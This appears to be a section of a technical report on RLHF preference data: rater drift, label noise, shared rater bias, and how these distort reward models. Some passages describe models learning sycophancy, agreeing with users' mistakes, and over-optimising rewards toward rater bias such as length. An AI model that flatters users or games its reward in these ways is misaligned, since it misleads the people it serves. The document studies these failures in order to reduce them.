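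The results depend on how much drift the developer expects. In a simulation with two raters per essay, a prior that allowed almost no drift smoothed out real changes, while one that allowed a lot made steady raters appear unstable.

A preference project could model reliability with the same structure, centring the logarithm of β_j in each period on its value in the previous period. Uto's figures wouldn't apply, though, because severity mostly cancels out when a rater compares two answers, and a choice between two answers contains less information than a score on a five-point scale.

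Each rater in the essay study saw the essays in random order, so a change in scores from one day to the next was unlikely to come from the essays. Preference projects usually lack this advantage. When every batch comes from a new policy, a drop in a rater's estimated reliability could come from the rater or from the answers.

### Fresh gold items and fixed anchors

Gold items made from the current policy's answers show the developer how accurate each rater is on those answers now. Twenty items would usually be enough to reveal Ana's decline, since she would get about 18 right at her old accuracy and about 11 at her new one. Gold items also protect against self-confirming weights, but only if the right answers don't come from the policy or from a reward model trained on the same labels.

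This takes considerable work. Experts have to establish the right answers, which becomes harder as the policy's mistakes become subtler, and raters have to spend time judging the items. If each of the 227 MultiPref raters judged 20 items, that would add 4,540 labels, or about 11% of the dataset, for a single version of the policy. Easier items would take less work but can miss a decline in accuracy. In the image-labelling data mentioned earlier, nine of the people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points had passed the attention checks.

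Anchor items are a fixed set of older comparisons that raters judge again in each period. They help separate changes in the rater from changes in the answers. If a rater does as well as before on the anchors but worse on fresh gold items, the new answers are probably harder for her. If she does worse on both, she has probably changed. But the anchors can't be used to set her new weight, because she might still be right on 90% of the old pairs and only 55% of the new ones.

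Changed answers on anchors don't necessarily indicate drift either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM. The median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of her pairs. Some of these differences may be justified, because the prompts were similar, not identical. Still, a developer needs to know how often a rater changes her answer within one period before interpreting changes between periods.

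*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a small check of this kind. Two people labelled the use of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. They kept the same label on 61 and 67 of these. The second person changed a label to "annoying" only twice and never changed one back, which is too few to establish drift. But her overall rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Because the items came in random order, the overall rate was a more sensitive sign of change than the repeats.

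Raters may start to recognise a small set of anchors, so the developer has to replace some of them from time to time but keep enough of the others to link ratings from one period to the next.

### Reliability that depends on the question

A single weight per rater can go out of date just because the mix of questions changes. If a programmer is right on 90% of coding pairs and 60% of medical ones, her average accuracy falls from 84% to 66% when the share of medical questions rises from 20% to 80%. Separate weights for the two subjects would still be correct, and would go out of date only if the answers within a subject changed. But each weight would be based on fewer labels. With ten subjects, the average MultiPref rater would have about 18 labels in each.

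*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. Raters may lack the knowledge or time to judge some answers, which the paper gives as one reason reward models overvalue length and undervalue factual correctness. In its test, the adjusted model valued features such as factuality more than existing methods did.

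The choice model can illustrate why. Let reliability depend on the question x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(x)·(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose raters pick the factually correct answer 60% of the time on questions that are hard to check. The standard model would score the two answers only 0.41 apart. If the developer knows that β is 0.2 on such questions, the same labels imply a difference of 2.0. The reward model then rewards correctness strongly, even though raters often failed to recognise it.

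The developer has to estimate β(x) from data other than these labels, such as gold items on the same kind of question. The correction also assumes that raters are right more often than not. If they pick the correct answer only 40% of the time because the wrong one sounds more convincing, the standard model scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher. Setting β to 0.2 would widen that gap to 2.0.

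## What rater errors do to a reward model

Standard training fits the labels as they are, so the reward model's scores reflect both raters' correct judgments and their mistakes. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between scores. Errors that favour one kind of answer raise its score, and collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias.

### Random flips

Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If misclicks and lapses flip 20% of the labels at random, the share that favours A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A reward model fitted to many of these labels learns a difference of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

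For any flip rate f below one half,

recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2f) × (true share − 0.5)

If raters flip labels at the same rate f on every pair, the flips don't change which answer scores higher, given enough labels, but they do shrink the score differences. When f is 20%, small differences shrink to 1 − 2f, or 60%, of their original size. Large differences shrink proportionally more, because the learned difference can't exceed ln((1 − f)/f), or 1.39.

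*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly for the policy to improve. But the size of the reward differences between answers affects how far the policy moves. With a penalty of size τ for drifting from the reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp(difference/τ). If τ is 0.5, the flips reduce that factor from 81 to 8. A developer could roughly compensate by weakening the penalty, but not exactly, because large and small differences shrink by different proportions.

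Flips also reduce how much information each label carries. On a close pair, a label with flip rate f carries (1 − 2f)² times as much information about the score difference as a clean label, so 1,000 such labels with 20% flips give about as much information as 360 clean ones.

A developer who knows the flip rate can put it into the choice formula, as Crowd-BT does, and recover the full difference of 2.20. *CleanRM* (2026) argues, however, that the chance of a wrong label differs from pair to pair, and proposes using a small set of clean labels alongside the noisy ones.

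Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. The average score difference on test pairs halved at about 16% flips for an 86-million-parameter reward model and at about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so neither model follows it exactly. With 10% flips, the smaller model's test accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

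The correlation between the smaller model's scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Wu reports a further rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation, and the ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones reduced average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so this is closer to flipping 25% of the labels than 50%. Sun and colleagues simulated raters with error rates from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry reward models worked best when the error rate was below about 10%. Above that, simple classifiers trained to predict whether a single answer won or lost its comparison worked better.

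### Pooling early and late batches

Developers often train one reward model on labels from several policies. If raters become less reliable as the policy improves, the flip rate differs between batches and the scores no longer shrink evenly.

For example, suppose early answers differ mainly in obvious faults and raters flip 10% of the labels, while late answers differ mainly in subtle faults and raters flip 30%. The reward model would then learn a true reward difference of 1 as 0.78 for an obvious fault and 0.37 for a subtle one, so it would compress the differences among the newest answers most. More labels at the same flip rate would make the 0.37 estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1.

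This uneven compression can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer has a small, obvious fault that lowers its quality by 0.6 units, and its rival has a subtle fault that lowers its quality by 1 unit. The first answer is better by 0.4. If the learned penalties for the two faults are additive, the reward model subtracts 0.47 from the first answer and 0.37 from the second, so it scores the worse answer higher.

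Correcting both batches with the average flip rate of 20% still leaves the two differences wrong, at 1.44 and 0.64. Using each batch's own rate restores both to 1, but the developer needs gold items from each batch to estimate the rates.

The error rate can rise without the flip rate rising, because raters with constant reliability make more mistakes on closer pairs. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for these mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with noise that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Although 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless choice, the relationship the study had found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The extra compression appears only if raters miss differences they would have noticed before, perhaps because the faults are subtler or the raters are tired.

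### Bias as quality

A reward model that sees only raters' choices learns their shared bias as part of the score. If every rater has a bias of 0.5 per hundred extra words, the reward model adds 0.5 for each hundred words. Correcting each rater's use of the scale, as PEBS does, leaves this error in place.

A bias that affects only some labels also reaches the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example in which distress shifts raters' choices by 15 percentage points on 20% of labels. On an otherwise even pair, the favoured answer's pooled share rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 between the two answers. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of writing the favoured answer rather than the other are then 3.3 times what they were. The paper has no data on whether distress shifts preference labels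 in this way.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a bias toward answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. It proves that if the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' preferences exactly, the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one determines whether agreeing answers get the higher average score.

A reward model that scores agreement lower on average can still make a policy agree with users more often. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user's mistake. Nine in ten of these beat a correcting answer 55% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of an agreeing answer winning are −0.28. With a strong KL penalty of 5, training lowers the share of agreeing answers slightly, from 50% to 49.4%. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the share rises to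 87%, because the policy avoids the bad answers and concentrates on the other agreeing ones. A developer who first trains with a strong penalty could therefore wrongly expect a weaker one to reduce agreement too.

Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This doesn't establish that raters caused the problem, because a reward model may lack the information to identify the right answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. That result is nearly automatic, because the researchers had sorted the prompts by reward scores, though they used scores for another model's answers. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when raters write their own prompts, as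 Meta's did for Llama 2, because a rater may share the mistaken belief in her prompt.

Training on pooled labels can also go wrong when no rater is biased. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one rater who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. Each prefers lukewarm coffee to the other's favourite, and a model that assumed a single rater learned to serve lukewarm coffee. The same happened with a small language model and two simulated raters, one who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and one who liked 30 to 50. After training, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste did. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without rater identifiers, but the same approach failed in the sentence experiment.

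### What weights do to the training signal

If a developer multiplies a label's loss by a weight w, the label's pull on the score difference becomes w·(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the label twice. It doesn't add information, however, so unequal weights make the scores depend more on fewer labels. The effective number of labels is

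(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 500 labels at Ana's original weight of 2.20 and 500 at Ben's 0.41, the effective number of labels is about 680 rather than 1,000. That loss of precision is worthwhile if Ana's labels are more accurate. If her weight is stale, or reflects only her agreement with the policy, the developer loses precision and also gives more weight to the wrong labels.

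Similar working conditions can reduce the effective number of labels further. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, and assumes a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. The standard formula divides the 1,000 labels by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, which gives an effective number of about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

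Weighting by agreement also removes close pairs. Suppose a quarter of the pairs come from the current policy, and a filter drops 60% of those and 10% of the older pairs. The current policy's pairs then make up only 13% of the remaining data. The next round of training has to choose between the current policy's answers, but the reward model has to score them mostly by extrapolating from older ones.

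A split vote is also evidence that the reward model should give the two answers similar scores. If one answer is 300 words longer, the split counts against a learned preference for length. A soft label keeps this evidence, which would be lost if the pair were dropped.

Dropping close pairs can still make sense. If the true gap is 0.2, a majority of 100 unbiased raters with a reliability of 1 favours the worse answer about one time in seven, so the reward model learns more about which answer is better if the same money is spent on clear pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) prioritises objective, uncontroversial pairs and discards those that raters can't decide. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), like its predecessor, keeps the three labels that agree most for each pair.

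*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports such filtering with a simulation in which the reward model did worse as more pairs became ambiguous. But the simulation turned clear pairs into ambiguous ones and kept the total number of pairs fixed, so it tests whether clear pairs are more useful than ambiguous ones, not whether deleting the ambiguous pairs from a dataset helps.

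Wu found that errors on close pairs were especially harmful. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is surprising because the loss formula gives a mistaken label more influence on a clear pair than on a close one. The experiment was also harsher than real rater error would be, since it flipped every label on the close pairs and random guessing would flip only half.

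Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt. When both answers to each prompt were of similar quality, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts did much better. However, the labels came from a reward model, and people may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a tax explanation.

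### Why test accuracy misleads

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it matches held-out human labels. If the model is right with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong independently of the model's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a·(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time agrees with 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of them. One that is right 80% of the time agrees with 65%, so the errors halve the measured difference between the two models, and even a perfect model would agree with only 75%. If 40% of the labels on a newer policy's answers are wrong, the first model's agreement falls to 58% even if it is as accurate as before. Label errors could partly explain the low agreement on the least clear Llama 2 pairs.

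Errors that raters share can make the worse reward model score higher. Suppose all raters pick the longer answer, which is better in 75% of test pairs. The labels again have a 25% error rate, but a reward model that scores answers by length alone matches every label, though it is right only 75% of the time. The model that is right 90% of the time still matches only 70% of them if its mistakes are unrelated to length. Held-out labels from the same raters therefore can't reveal a bias that those raters share.

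*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer. If the errors in HH-RLHF were random, a perfect reward model would match about 61% of the labels. But Wu's smaller model matched more than 61% of test labels even after training on data with 30% of the labels flipped. Either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

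Test accuracy is still useful when it is measured on the right data. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy on human preferences predicted people's ratings of the trained policy better than the other measures did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weaker relationship, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted policy improvement much less well than its accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. One reason may be that benchmarks often lack the current policy's answers, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Developers should therefore test reward models on fresh answers from the current policy, labeled by experts who have time to check them.

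### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward while the true quality of its answers falls. Rater bias can cause it even if the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

Suppose the ideal answer to a question is 300 words long, and quality falls by ((length − 300)/200)² as answers get longer or shorter. Raters have a bias of 0.5 per hundred words. The table shows what the reward model learns when their reliability is 1 and when it is 0.5, with the same bias in both cases.

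| Length in words | True quality | Reward, reliability 1 | Reward, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 500 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 600 | −2.25 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

A policy that starts with 100-word answers first improves as it gains reward. With a reliability of 1, it then overshoots the ideal length and settles at 400 words if nothing else holds it back. With a reliability of 0.5, it continues to 500 words, where its answers are no better than they were at the start. The bias is the same size in both cases, but it has more influence in the second because the raters are worse at seeing quality.

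The reward model can also be wrong about kinds of answers that its training data didn't include. Collecting labels on the current policy's answers and retraining addresses this second problem. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and also to measure true quality. After one round, policies that had drifted far from their starting point had true scores below zero. After four rounds, policies that had drifted equally far had positive scores, although the gains faded after the third round.

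Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. This may be mostly because it provided more data, since mixing old and new labels did only slightly better than using the newest alone when the total number of labels was fixed. The most reliable approach used labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version did not recover easily.

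*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that collecting new labels during training worked better than using a fixed dataset, again with simulated raters. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found cases in which answers from the current policy didn't help DPO, and argued that the diversity and quality of the answers also matter.

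The simulated raters in Wolf and colleagues' study were as accurate in the last round as in the first. Real raters might become less reliable, and pooling their labels would then compress the newest differences most. Retraining also can't correct a bias the raters share. In the length example, new labels on 500-word answers would have the same bias as the old ones.

### Records a training team needs

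A team can investigate these problems only if it stores more than the prompt, the two answers and the choice.

| Record | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|
| Rater identity, under a pseudonym | Each rater's reliability and bias, and how many labels depend on a few people |
| Date and time | Fatigue within a session and drift between weeks |
| Policy version behind each answer | Flip rates for each batch, and whether a weight is stale |
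| Order of the answers on the screen | Position bias |
| Repeated items, linked to the first showing | Self-consistency, and changes in the rater while the answers stay the same |

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, datasets available for outside analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and they usually lack information about workload, breaks and earlier tasks. The paper suggests looking for sudden changes in the labels around new guidelines or model versions, so the team should also record when each guideline or model version was introduced.

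*IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about social influence in teenagers' communication, provides some of these records. It identifies each rater and batch, and it includes 749 pairs of judgements that the same people made at the start and end of the project.

Teams should also keep the labels they exclude. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or unusual behaviour. Without the dropped labels, no one can check whether such a filter removed careless raters or a minority view.

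Raters' written reasons can't replace a log of what they clicked. Wu had 50 people compare answers and four times showed each person the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters noticed only 9% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, some of their reasons fitted the answer they had rejected, some fitted the answer they had chosen, and some were too vague to match either.

Software can also change a label after the rater submits it. Wu cites a scoring bug in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only when someone inspected the data by hand, months after release. A team can recalculate its labels after such a discovery only if it has kept the original ratings, not just "chosen" and "rejected".
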